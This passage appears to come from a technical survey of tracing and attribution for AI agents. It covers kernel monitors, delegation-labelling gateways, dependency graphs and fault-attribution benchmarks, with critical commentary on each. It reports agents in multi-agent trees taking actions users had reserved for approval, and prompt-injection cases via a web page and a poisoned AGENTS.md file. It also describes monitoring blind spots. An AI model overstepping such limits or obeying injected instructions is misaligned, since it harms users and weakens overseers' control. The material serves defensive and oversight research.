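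The clues work less well when subagents run in parallel. If two subagents in the same scaffold process receive responses 200 milliseconds apart that contain the same test command, the two resulting commands have the same parent, fall within the same time window and contain the same text. None of the three clues shows which subagent started which command, so Zheng and colleagues' claim that the clues together establish causes definitively is too strong.

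In the last step, a second language model reads the joined record and looks for anything suspicious. Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases. In the first case, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second case, the model recognised that a research agent was repeating a failing web search. In the third, 3,153 events from a team of six coding subagents showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked.

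These cases show that the joined record can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight links an action to the wrong response. The team of six agents would have been a good case for measuring this.

They also timed Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs of each. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later measured AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs of each:

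| Task | Slowdown in the original tests | Slowdown measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The averages agree but the individual figures don't, probably because model response times vary so much between runs. A slowdown of around 3% seems a fair estimate.

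eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for a recent version, lists some practical limits. Recording through eBPF requires Linux and root access, although the agent itself can run as an ordinary user. AgentSight can't capture Cursor's model traffic this way, so it reads Cursor's own session files instead. A parent link missing from those files could therefore be missing from AgentSight's record too. The captured data can include prompts, responses and file paths, and eunomia-bpf advises users to treat it as sensitive.

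### Agent-Warden

AgentSight follows the process tree, so it can fail to trace work back to an agent when the only link is a file, such as a script that the agent writes for the system's scheduler to run later.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by attaching a label to the agent's process and copying it under four rules:

| Event | Where the label goes |
|---|---|
| A labelled process starts another process | to the child |
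| A labelled process writes to a file | to the file |
| A process reads a labelled file | to that process |
| A labelled child process exits | to its parent |

The label is attached to the file's inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it. Failed reads and writes don't spread the label.

Cui and colleagues express the rules as a calculation. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each process or file that has the label at time $t$. Let $C^{(t)}$ be a matrix with a one wherever the current event can pass the label from one item to another. Then

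$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right),$$

where $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition. An item has the label after an event if it had it before or if the event passed it on. The ones and zeros show only whether something has a connection to a monitored agent. To find the route, an investigator needs the list of events that Agent-Warden sends to an ordinary program, which assembles them into a graph.

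The main test used a scripted task in which an unrelated program read a file that the agent's script had written:

| Step | Event | What gains the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts a script | the script |
| 2 | The script writes a temporary file | the file |
| 3 | The script starts `mv`, which renames the file | `mv` |
| 4 | An unrelated monitoring script starts `cat` | nothing |
| 5 | `cat` reads the renamed file | `cat` |
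| 6 | `cat` exits | the monitoring script |

Langfuse, a tool that traces agents at the application level, did not connect steps 4 to 6 to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines, with each of its two methods for storing labels. This is good evidence that the rules work as designed, but Cui and colleagues wrote the task to produce this chain, so the result doesn't show how often Agent-Warden would label unrelated work on a busy machine.

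Step 6 shows how that could happen. The exit rule keeps short-lived helpers connected to whatever started them, but it applies even if the parent never uses the child's output. Anything the monitoring script writes from then on also gets the label, a form of dependence explosion. Orphaned processes make this worse because, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, the exit rule may label systemd instead of the original parent. The first rule, read literally, would then label every service systemd started afterwards.

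In a test that repeated a sequence of process and file operations 1,000 times, Agent-Warden added 0.2% or 1.1% to the running time on a machine with an AMD processor, depending on the storage method, and 3.5% on an ARM machine. The AMD figures are smaller than the variation between runs. The workload only imitated an agent, so these figures aren't directly comparable with AgentSight's.

Agent-Warden doesn't yet follow data through pipes, network connections, shared memory or files that a program maps into its memory. The lack of pipe tracking matters for coding agents, which often join shell commands with pipes. The labels exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts and can disappear earlier if the kernel needs the space. Agent-Warden doesn't read prompts, so an investigator can't use it to determine which model response led to an action.

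### Labels for individual model requests

AgentLoupe combines the two approaches. It reads model traffic as AgentSight does, but gives each new prompt a number and passes that number to the processes, files and network connections involved. In a test by Bao and colleagues, an agent created a scheduled job. The system's scheduler later ran the job, which opened a connection for an attacker, and AgentLoupe traced that connection back to the agent's interaction with the model.

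In the other test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a project's `AGENTS.md` file, which holds standing instructions for agents. A later session read the file and, when a user made an ordinary request, ran the attacker's command. AgentLoupe gave the later request its own number and recorded a link to the earlier one, so an investigator could see where the instruction came from without treating both sessions as one piece of work. Giving each independent prompt its own number also limits how far a label can spread.

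AgentLoupe slowed the three timed tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, more than AgentSight did on two of them. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but leave a direct comparison for future work. They haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or loses a real one, and they report no test with several subagents sharing a process.

A kernel monitor can also block actions. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project that requires tests before each commit (a saved set of changes in the project's history). A check on tool calls can miss a commit made by a script that the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane checks actions in the kernel, where the script's commit is also visible, and reports to the agent which rule it broke.

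An agent running under ActPlane can write its own rules but can't weaken those loaded before it started, so ActPlane enforces attenuation for the limits it covers. In a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. It slowed agent tasks by 1.9%. A rule that names one program can still miss another that does the same thing.

### What AgentCgroup measured

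Kernel monitoring can also help show who used a machine's resources. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) first measured the resources that coding agents use. They ran Claude Code 144 times on 111 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of programming problems from real projects. They ran all 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model running on the test machine, and 33 of them also with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet. Each run had its own container with no resource limits. They sampled memory and processor use every second and recorded when each tool call began and ended.

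Work outside the model took 55% to 60% of the total time. Most of that was startup, which took 31% to 48% of the total, while tool calls took 13% to 24%. Startup was slow mainly because Podman had to prepare container images of several gigabytes, so a company that reused its containers would probably spend much less time on it.

Claude Code itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Tool calls typically raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the peaks lasted only a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical-imaging project, memory peaked at 4,060 MB against an average of 264 MB:

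$$\frac{4060}{264} \approx 15.4.$$

Zheng and colleagues then checked how many of the memory bursts above 300 MB happened during tool calls:

| Model | Share of time spent in tool calls | Share of memory bursts during tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.5% | 98.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 35.8% | 67.3% |

With Haiku, an investigator who knew when a burst happened could nearly always match it to a tool call, but with GLM, almost a third of the bursts fell outside any call. Even when a burst falls within a call, a background program left over from an earlier call may have caused it.

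Memory can also build up across calls, so the call that reaches a memory limit may not be the one that used most of the memory. In 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. In the worst case, these repeated attempts left 502 MB unreleased.

The type of tool is also a poor guide to how much memory a call will need. Peak memory for shell commands averaged 4 GB in the medical-imaging project and 291 MB in a video-streaming one. Past runs are unreliable guides too. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent produced a different solution each time.

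### A cgroup for each tool call

A container's memory counter gives only a total. If $B$ is the memory that Claude Code itself uses and $m_i(t)$ is the amount used by tool call $i$ at time $t$, the counter shows

$$M(t) = B + \sum_i m_i(t).$$

If Claude Code is using 185 MB, one subagent's tests 518 MB and another subagent's Git command 14 MB, the counter reads 717 MB. It would read the same if the tests and the Git command were using 266 MB each.

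A single limit on the container has the same weakness. If an administrator sets it near the peak, more than 90% of the allowance usually goes unused. If the limit is near the average, a short burst can make the kernel kill a process, and the agent may lose its whole conversation.

Zheng and colleagues therefore put each shell command in its own cgroup inside the agent's cgroup. A small program wrapped around the shell creates the group, moves the command into it, records the command's peak memory and duration, and deletes the group when the command exits. In the example, the tests and the Git command would have separate readings of 518 MB and 14 MB.

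These peaks would be awkward to use for billing, because different calls reach them at different times:

$$\max_t \sum_i m_i(t) \le \sum_i \max_t m_i(t).$$

If two calls run one after the other and each peaks at 500 MB, their peaks add up to 1,000 MB, although the calls never used more than 500 MB at once. The groups' names contain process numbers and times but don't identify the subagent.

AgentCgroup also lets an agent state in advance whether a command will need a lot of memory, and the wrapper uses this to set a soft limit. If the kernel kills the command anyway, the wrapper returns a message with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller.

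The preliminary evaluation of AgentCgroup replayed memory records from one high-priority and two low-priority sessions at 50 times their original speed. The sessions needed about 1,233 MB in total, but only 1,100 MB was available. The kernel killed one of the low-priority processes when AgentCgroup was off, but all three finished when it was on, because it slowed the low-priority sessions' memory requests. The high-priority session took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB available, 95% of the high-priority session's memory requests finished within 50 milliseconds, compared with 71 milliseconds without AgentCgroup.

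Each session in these tests had one cgroup, so the results show that AgentCgroup can protect one agent from others, but they don't test the separate cgroups for tool calls. Zheng and colleagues also leave live agents and the advance estimates for future work. The prototype needs changes to the kernel's memory controller that Linux had not adopted by late May 2026, when Zhu (2026, *mm*) posted a seventh version of them for comment.

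### Authority and other machines

Suppose one of Alice's test programs opens the billing database. The kernel can record the program, its parent, the file and Alice's user ID. It would record the same things whether Alice had asked for this, the subagent had never received her rule against it, or a malicious web page had misled the agent. A tool that also captures prompts could help tell these cases apart. But like a provenance graph, it couldn't show whether Alice had the right to use the team's cloud key.

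The record is also limited to the local machine. If Alice's test program asks the cloud service to start ten servers, AgentLoupe's labels stay in her own kernel's memory and don't reach those servers. AgentCgroup would count the few megabytes the test program needed to send the request, but none of the memory on the ten servers.

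## What logs can and cannot reconstruct about delegated work

A kernel record can list every program that Alice's agent started and still not show which of her requests each one served. This matters most when the agent works on several requests at once with the same account and tools. Surapani and colleagues call it an "attribution gap" when nobody can trace an authenticated call to a task a human authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it passes every formal check and looks legitimate.

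Mishra and Sharad prove that if a log contains no information about delegations, even a perfect reader can't always recover them.

### Two tasks and six events

Suppose Alice gives one agent two tasks in the same minute. The first is a summary of test results for her team, and for this the agent may read the customer list. The second is a note to an outside contractor, and for this it may not. The log shows six actions by the same agent under Alice's name, and at least two histories fit it:

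| Event | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$: read the test report | summary | summary |
| $e_2$: read the customer list | summary | note |
| $e_3$: search the team's chat | summary | summary |
| $e_4$: write the summary | summary | summary |
| $e_5$: write the note | note | note |
| $e_6$: send the note to the contractor | note | note |

The agent kept to Alice's rule in history A but broke it in history B, where the contractor may now have customer details. The entry for $e_2$ has the same time, user, agent, tool and file in both histories.

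Mishra and Sharad describe the problem with these objects:

- $E$ is the set of events, and $\mathrm{attr}$ gives each event's attributes, such as its user, action and time.
- $R_{\text{causal}}$ contains the recorded links between events, such as those between parent and child spans.
- $D$ is the set of delegations, here $d_1$ for the summary and $d_2$ for the note.
- $R_{\text{auth}}$ pairs each delegation with the events that ran under it.

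An ordinary log contains the events, their attributes and the causal links, but not $R_{\text{auth}}$. Logging therefore works like a function that throws the last relation away:

$$F(E, R_{\text{causal}}, \mathrm{attr}, D, R_{\text{auth}}) = (E, R_{\text{causal}}, \mathrm{attr}).$$

For the proof, choose two different sets of events that might belong to $d_1$, and give the rest to $d_2$. In Alice's case these are $S_A = \{e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4\}$ and $S_B = \{e_1, e_3, e_4\}$. They produce two different relations:

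$$R_A = \{(d_1, e) : e \in S_A\} \cup \{(d_2, e) : e \notin S_A\},$$

$$R_B = \{(d_1, e) : e \in S_B\} \cup \{(d_2, e) : e \notin S_B\}.$$

Since $F$ discards the relation, both histories produce the same log. Any method that works from the log alone must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

The same argument works for any log with two or more events and two delegations. If each delegation covers at least one of the six events, there are $2^6 - 2 = 62$ possible assignments of events to delegations. A seventh event raises that to 126, so recording more actions in the same format gives an investigator more possible assignments to sort out.

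Mishra and Sharad also give an example in which an agent makes five calls, each with its own trace, to a document store and a chat service. An investigator would find one task by grouping the calls by time, two by grouping them by tool, and five by grouping them by trace.

### What the proof assumes

The proof applies only if no event carries a delegation label or anything equivalent. If Alice's scaffold had given each task to its own subagent and logged the subagent's identifier with every call, the two histories would have produced different logs. An access token issued for only one of the tasks would also have made the logs differ.

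The proof also treats every assignment as possible, but an investigator may be able to rule some out. If the contractor task had run with a credential that couldn't open the customer list, for example, history B would be impossible. Timing and content can also make one history much more likely than another, so an investigator may be able to make a well-founded guess even though the proof excludes certainty.

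So the result is a good argument for recording the delegation when the action happens, and a poor argument that agent logs are useless.

Nian and colleagues similarly allow three results when an auditor checks a record against a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the auditor can never tell whether the agent complied, however many events the system logs. Alice's rule about the customer list depends on the task, and her log has no field for the task.

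Trace identifiers are an unreliable substitute for that field. One delegation may span several traces, for example when an agent retries a step or a tool doesn't support tracing, and one trace may contain work done under several delegations.

### A gateway that labels each tool call

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway between agents and their tools. For each call, the gateway identifies the user and agent, attaches a delegation identifier, translates the tool's name for the operation into a common verb such as "read" or "share", and records the call.

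Suppose Alice's main agent hands the contractor's note to a subagent, which then reads the customer list. The main fields of the record might be:

| Field | Value | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `delegation_id` | `del-3` | yes |
| `delegation_parent_id` | `del-2`, Alice's delegation for the note | no |
| `principal.user_id` | `alice` | yes |
| `agent.agent_id` | `subagent-7` | yes |
| `tool.name` | `files` | yes |
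| `action.semantic` | `read` | yes |

An investigator can now retrieve everything that happened under `del-2` and its descendants, in any tool and any trace. The parent field is optional because a subagent may instead inherit its parent's identifier. If a system neither records the parent nor passes on its identifier, the subagent's work becomes a separate delegation with no link to Alice's request. A call that arrives without a delegation gets a record marked as unbound, so the gap is at least visible.

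The gateway has to issue or check the identifiers, because an agent that could write its own could attribute its actions to somebody else's task. Mishra and Sharad treat anything else the agent supplies as a hint. Their gateway also flags an identifier that appears under two users.

That check wouldn't catch a mix-up between two tasks belonging to the same user. If one scaffold process runs both of Alice's tasks over one connection, the gateway can confirm that the calls come from her session, but it probably has to rely on the scaffold's labels to match each call to a task. Separate connections or credentials for each task would reduce that reliance.

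### What the experiment measured

Mishra and Sharad tested the idea mostly on simulated work, with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. They simulated three kinds of task, with 3,000 runs of each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then combines the results. In the second, several agents cooperate, and in the third, there are many retries. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace identifier.

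They compared the gateway with three ways of grouping events without delegation labels. The first used traces, falling back on session or task identifiers. The second grouped events by time, using windows of five seconds, 30 seconds and two minutes. The third combined traces, sessions, time, user, agent and tool, roughly as a security team might do today.

For each method, the table gives the median ambiguity (the number of groupings that remained possible) and the median recall (the share of a delegation's events that the method found).

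| Kind of task | Traces | Time window | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 1; 0.06 | 169; 1 | 1,543; 1 |
| Several agents | 1; 1 | 10,856; 1 | 107,718; 1 |
| Retries | 1; 0.04 | 130; 1 | 1,107; 1 |

Grouping by trace produced a single grouping, but for two of the three kinds of task it missed nearly all of the delegation. A typical delegation in those tasks was scattered across 35 or 55 disconnected pieces of trace. The other methods usually found all the events but left a great many groupings possible. The time-window method's recall at the fifth percentile fell to 0.79 with parallel reads and 0.68 with retries.

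In their discussion, Mishra and Sharad attribute the 10,856 to the trace method and the 0.79 to the combination. This contradicts their results table, which is the source of the figures above.

A recall of 1 also doesn't show that a method grouped events correctly, because recall doesn't penalise adding events from other tasks. A method that put the whole log into one group would score 1. The ambiguity figures suggest something like this happened, but a measure of wrongly added events would have shown it directly.

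The gateway scored an ambiguity of 1 and a recall of 1 on the events it covered, but these scores were almost guaranteed because the correct answers came from records made at the same gateway. The experiment is therefore evidence about how badly the alternatives can fail under simulated conditions chosen to be difficult for them, but not that a gateway in a real company would attach the right labels.

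Coverage matters at least as much. The simulation sent about 80% of tool calls through the gateway. If a delegated agent makes 100 calls and 80 pass through, the gateway can label all 80 correctly and the log will still be missing the other 20. Investigators can compare the log with a list of the agent's tools and notice one that never appears, but the agent may not have needed that tool. A tool's absence from the log is stronger evidence that the agent didn't use it if the network forces every call through the gateway.

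Alice's failing test is a hard case for this design. A gateway built into the agent's tool library would record the shell command but not the cloud call made by the test program that the command started. A proxy on the network connection could also record the cloud call, but it would still need a way to link that call to the right delegation.

Mishra and Sharad also built a small working deployment, which made real tool calls and produced about 70,000 events. They used it to estimate cost:

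| | Without delegation fields | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each record | 341 bytes | 588 bytes |
| Added delay, median | | 0.01 ms |
| Added delay, 95th percentile | | 0.29 ms |
| Steps in a typical investigator's query | 6 to 14 | 1 to 3 |

The delay is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. The extra 247 bytes could add up. At the busiest setting in the simulation, with two million delegations a day and 500 events in each, they would come to

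$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 500 \times 247\ \text{bytes} \approx 247\ \text{GB per day}.$$

At the quietest setting, with 200,000 delegations of 20 events each, the extra data would be about 1 GB.

### Recording dependencies or inferring them

A delegation label would place $e_2$ under the right task, but it wouldn't show whether anything from the customer list ended up in the note. To find that out, an investigator needs to know which steps used the results of which other steps.

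*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) sorts dependencies between steps by their basis. An observed dependency rests on accesses recorded in the trace, such as two steps touching the same file. A declared dependency comes from extra logging, and an inferred one rests on an assumption. The weakest such assumption is that every step used everything before it, which brings back the dependence explosion of early provenance graphs. Even an observed dependency shows only that two steps touched the same thing, not that the second relied on it.

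*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) uses an extension of W3C's PROV vocabulary to record dependencies as the agent works. A developer adds a marker to each tool's code and sends model requests through a wrapper. The software then saves each tool's inputs and outputs, saves each model request's prompt, response and settings, and links each tool run to the model request that informed it. The largest unit of work, called a campaign, can also be linked to a person or organisation, so these records can lead back to an originator.

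Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, a physics model scores the options for the next one, and an agent chooses among them, taking its earlier choices into account. One bad choice can therefore affect every later layer. They show five queries, including one that finds the prompt and response behind a surprising choice at layer 2 and another that traces a faulty choice forward to everything it affected.

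These questions are useful, and the last would be tedious to answer from an ordinary transcript. However, the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and Souza and colleagues give no figures for accuracy or overhead. An unmarked tool would also be missing from the graph unless another part of the system recorded it.

AgentTrails needs no preparation, because it works from logs that already exist. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe how it builds its graph:

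1. It collects identifiers from each tool's output, such as file names and web addresses.
2. If a later call mentions one of them, it adds a dependency.
3. It lists weaker matches, such as shared values or search terms, as candidates.
4. A language model proposes changes to the draft graph, and the software rejects any that refer to missing items, break the graph's format or make a step depend on a later one.

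If the subagent saved the customer list as `customers-17.csv` and a later call attached that file to the note, the second step would find the link. If the subagent instead copied two names from memory into the text, AgentTrails would find only a weak match, and the same names might also appear in the test report. The graph keeps exact matches, weaker matches and the model's changes distinct, so an investigator can decide how much to trust each one.

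Wu and colleagues demonstrated AgentTrails on a physics calculation and on several attempts at a genetics task. They also labelled 234 dependencies by hand in ten traces, but had not finished the full evaluation when they published. So neither system has results showing how often its links are wrong.

Zhao found no large collection of agent runs with reliable labels for what each step relied on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the complete chain of provenance. It also found few systems with any reported protection against tampering with the record.

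Without such labels, researchers have to test dependencies indirectly. Zhao used a graph of recovered dependencies to predict which runs would fail, then compared the results with those from a rewired graph that kept the number of earlier steps each step depended on but changed which ones. Zhao had preregistered the prediction that the recovered graph would do better. After correction for multiple tests, it did not reliably outperform the rewired graph on any of the six collections. This doesn't mean the recovered links were wrong, since two of the four graph measurements couldn't change under the rewiring. But a graph can help predict failures even if its individual links are wrong, so good predictions are weak evidence for any one link.

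### Tests with a known cause

Researchers can get firmer answers by creating a fault themselves, or having experts label one, and then checking whether a model can find it in the log. Finding where a fault began is different from tracing the delegation behind it, but an incomplete log causes similar problems for both.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in 216 simulated runs and added 96 runs without faults. In each faulty run, one component selected the wrong record, and nothing visibly went wrong until several steps later. Five language models then read different versions of the logs. When the logs kept only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for traces, the models recognised almost every failed run but picked the step that caused the failure at most 0.5% of the time.

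Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs with identical visible logs but different causes, like Alice's two histories, so the only correct response was to decline to name a cause. Telling the models to check the evidence first reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of them. The other two named a cause every time. A company that asks a language model to investigate an incident could therefore receive a confident answer that the log can't support.

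Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, used 220 failures from three existing agent systems, with causes labelled by experts. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, ran simulated business tasks in which agents exchanged messages and one participant misbehaved. The same model looked for the responsible agent in the messaging software's own logs, and then in records that linked each message to the agent that used it and the result. All three groups found that fuller records helped:

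| Test | What the model had to find | Sparse record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Pu | step that caused the failure | at most 0.5% | 33.8% to 97.2%, depending on the model |
| Chen and colleagues | decisive step | 17% | 30% |
| Liu and colleagues | responsible agent | 29.7% | 95.5% |

The last row uses F1, a score that penalizes both blaming the wrong agents and missing the faulty ones, while the others give the share of correct answers. The tasks differ too much for the rows to be compared. The faults in the first and third tests were planted, so real incidents may be harder.

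In Liu and colleagues' test, one messaging system scored zero with its own logs. Those logs recorded identities, logins and calls in some detail, but not which agent used a result or what happened because of it. Another system, whose central coordinator tracked sessions and routes, scored 69% with its own logs.

Even with the complete trace, the model in Chen and colleagues' study correctly identified the decisive step only 30.3% of the time. Re-running the system from suspicious points raised accuracy to just 33.3%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) extends this method by repeating a step many times and measuring how the chance of failure changes, though its checks used artificial cases with known causes.

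The experts didn't always agree either. Chen and colleagues also had to adopt a rule about blame. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent whose job is to catch it misses it, they count the second agent's step as the decisive one. That is reasonable for someone repairing the system, but an insurer or a court might prefer a different rule and would then reach a different answer from the same log.

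If the log is missing, the text may still preserve some evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal for each agent in the words that agent generates. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. When all agent identifiers were removed, a separate measure of attribution to agents was only 21.5% to 24.5%, although other methods did worse. The signal has to be in place before the incident, so this method also labels work as it happens.

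### Attribution and intent

A delegation label can be correct even if Alice didn't want the action. Suppose the subagent reads a malicious web page while preparing the note, and the page leads it to send the customer list to a stranger. Mishra and Sharad's gateway would record this under `del-3`, and so under Alice's request, because the subagent used that authority. As with a kernel record, the entry would look the same if Alice had asked for the list to be sent.

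The label also doesn't show that the delegation allowed the action. To check that, an auditor has to compare the action with the limits Alice set, which the record isn't required to include.

Logs can show when an agent's work starts to go beyond the original request. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, a user asks for a summary of the last quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay, and then posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. A simple detector could compare the later actions with the early ones, flag the new kind of data and the wider audience, and check whether anyone had approved the change. But the agent might have had a good reason to look at pay, and the alert would look the same whether the cause was a malicious document, a vague request or an ordinary change of plan.

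Deciding who is responsible takes more than the label. Hu and colleagues first measure a party's causal contribution as $P_1 - P_0$, where $P_1$ is the chance of harm in the run as it happened and $P_0$ is the chance in an imagined run without that party's relevant decisions. Suppose the company that supplies Alice's agent had switched off a check on outgoing files, raising the chance of a leak from 5% to 30%. The company's contribution would be 25 percentage points. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, it would be responsible only if it could also reasonably have foreseen such a leak, judged by what a well-informed company in its position should have known.

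No log contains the 5%, so someone would have to estimate it by repeating the run with the check switched on. Hu and colleagues describe their measure as a theoretical anchor, not something anyone observes directly. They divide responsibility among the people and organisations that build, deploy or maintain the system's parts, and assign the rest to institutions such as regulators and standards bodies. Read literally, this division leaves no share for a stranger who only wrote the malicious web page.

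## Tests and incidents in which limits did not follow delegated work

Alice's rule about the billing database can fail without a malicious web page. The main agent may leave the rule out of a task message, or a subagent may receive it and ignore it. In 2026, several research groups measured how often such failures happen, mostly in simulated office work with no attacker.

### Reserved actions in 600 office tasks

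Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave agents 600 tasks from fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. In each task, the user asked for some work but reserved certain steps for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while also having access to a tool for faxing it. Users reserved an average of about three actions per task, and 99% of the reserved actions were irreversible.

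Some agents worked alone. Others worked as peers who passed tasks among themselves, or in trees where supervisors divided up the work and only the agents at the bottom used the tools. These are the averages for five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol):

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required steps done | Tasks with a reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|
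| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Tree with one level of supervisors, two workers | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels, four workers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels, eight workers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The trees got more done and overstepped their limits far more often. The number of agents can't explain the difference in overstepping, since eight peers overstepped about as rarely as one agent.

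A language model also judged whether the user's restriction was still intact when it reached the agent that acted. Even in the deepest trees, over 70% of the losses happened at the first hand-off, when the lead agent restated the request. The earlier calculation, which gave a rule the same 0.9 chance of surviving each rewrite, would therefore be misleading here.

Xu and colleagues attribute the trees' results to this restating, but their figures support that for only some of the models. In three-level trees, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found the restriction weakened or missing in only 1.3%. In a separate check, the judge caught 83% of the weakened or missing restrictions that people had labelled, so missed cases probably don't explain the difference, and most of the agents that took reserved actions seem to have had the restriction and broken it.

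GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Its teams lost the restriction in 44.7% of runs, but its trees took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol supervised workers running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the trees took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for trees made up entirely of Nano. A company that had tested only Sol would have had little warning of the higher rate in mixed trees.

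Xu and colleagues tried two fixes. In both, a separate agent turned the user's request into a policy that classed each tool as available now, available only after approval, or never available.

- **Checking against the original request.** The software kept the policy outside the team and compared every call with it. This reduced reserved actions in every model configuration and blocked at most 3.5% of the calls that the task required.
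- **Passing the policy down.** Each agent handed the policy to the next and could narrow it but not widen it. This eliminated reserved actions but blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, and task completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

The second repair enforced attenuation perfectly but failed in practice because supervisors couldn't predict what their workers would need and removed too much. The first repair would probably have stopped more reserved actions if a person had been answering the confirmation requests, which the main runs all approved automatically.

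The traces in these tests were complete, so the researchers could find the hand-off where each restriction disappeared. The tasks were synthetic and included no coding, so the rates may not carry over to an agent like Alice's.

### Requirements that become advice

A hand-off between agents can also mention a restriction without presenting it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a document that nobody may send outside the company before a security review. A reviewing agent notices that the security approval is missing. The hand-off to the next agent mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can wait, and the next agent tries to send the document.

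Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. They varied how the hand-off presented the obstacle. The agent that acted saw only the hand-off, not the full policy.

| How the hand-off presented the obstacle | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
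| Summarised, keeping a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly framed as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for a later agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Sun and colleagues chose conditions likely to weaken the requirement, so these rates don't show how often ordinary hand-offs go wrong. The middle column also counts some hand-offs that lost only a supporting detail, such as a safe alternative. The acting agent was instructed that a caveat was no reason to stop, which made a forbidden action more likely once a hand-off had turned the requirement into a caveat.

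Sun and colleagues tested ways to repair hand-offs. They ran each of 64 hand-offs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor setups. Without any repair, the agents chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full description of the obstacle reduced this to zero. Telling the agents to check for authorization, without changing the hand-off, reduced it to 1.6%.

With that second repair, the limit held but 95.3% of the hand-offs were still damaged. An auditor who looked only at the final actions would have found almost nothing wrong. Another agent that later used one of the damaged hand-offs without the extra instruction could still make the mistake.

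Agents can lose facts as well as rules when they hand off work. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) used 100 variants of a bank's customer checks to track facts that had to pass through two hand-offs to reach the agent making the decision. With Qwen2.5-32B, a fixed sequence of agents lost 9 of 16 such facts, and a coordinator with subagents lost 22 of 26. With the stronger gpt-4.1-mini, the sequence lost 1 of 30 and the coordinator setup lost 1 of 18. A single agent lost none because it made no hand-offs.

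The deciding agent failed to escalate a suspicious case when a warning sign disappeared, and escalated a harmless one when a fact that cleared the customer disappeared. The samples are small and both models are old. Li and Wang suggest that stronger models lose less information, but Sol's 44.7% in *MasDrift* is a good reason not to count on that.

### Signed lists of requirements

Software could sign the rules to protect them from being rewritten. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a coordinating agent list each of the user's requirements as an exact quotation plus a condition that a program could check. Ordinary code then signed the list, verified the signature on arrival, and compared the final decision with every condition. If the decision failed a condition and one repair attempt didn't fix it, the system took no action.

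In tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, signed lists of requirements cut the share of runs under attack that ended in an unsafe decision from 69.4% to 9.0%. Signing let the software detect any change made to a requirement on the way. The remaining unsafe decisions disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the agent's list with a perfect one, so the agent's mistakes in writing the list had caused them.

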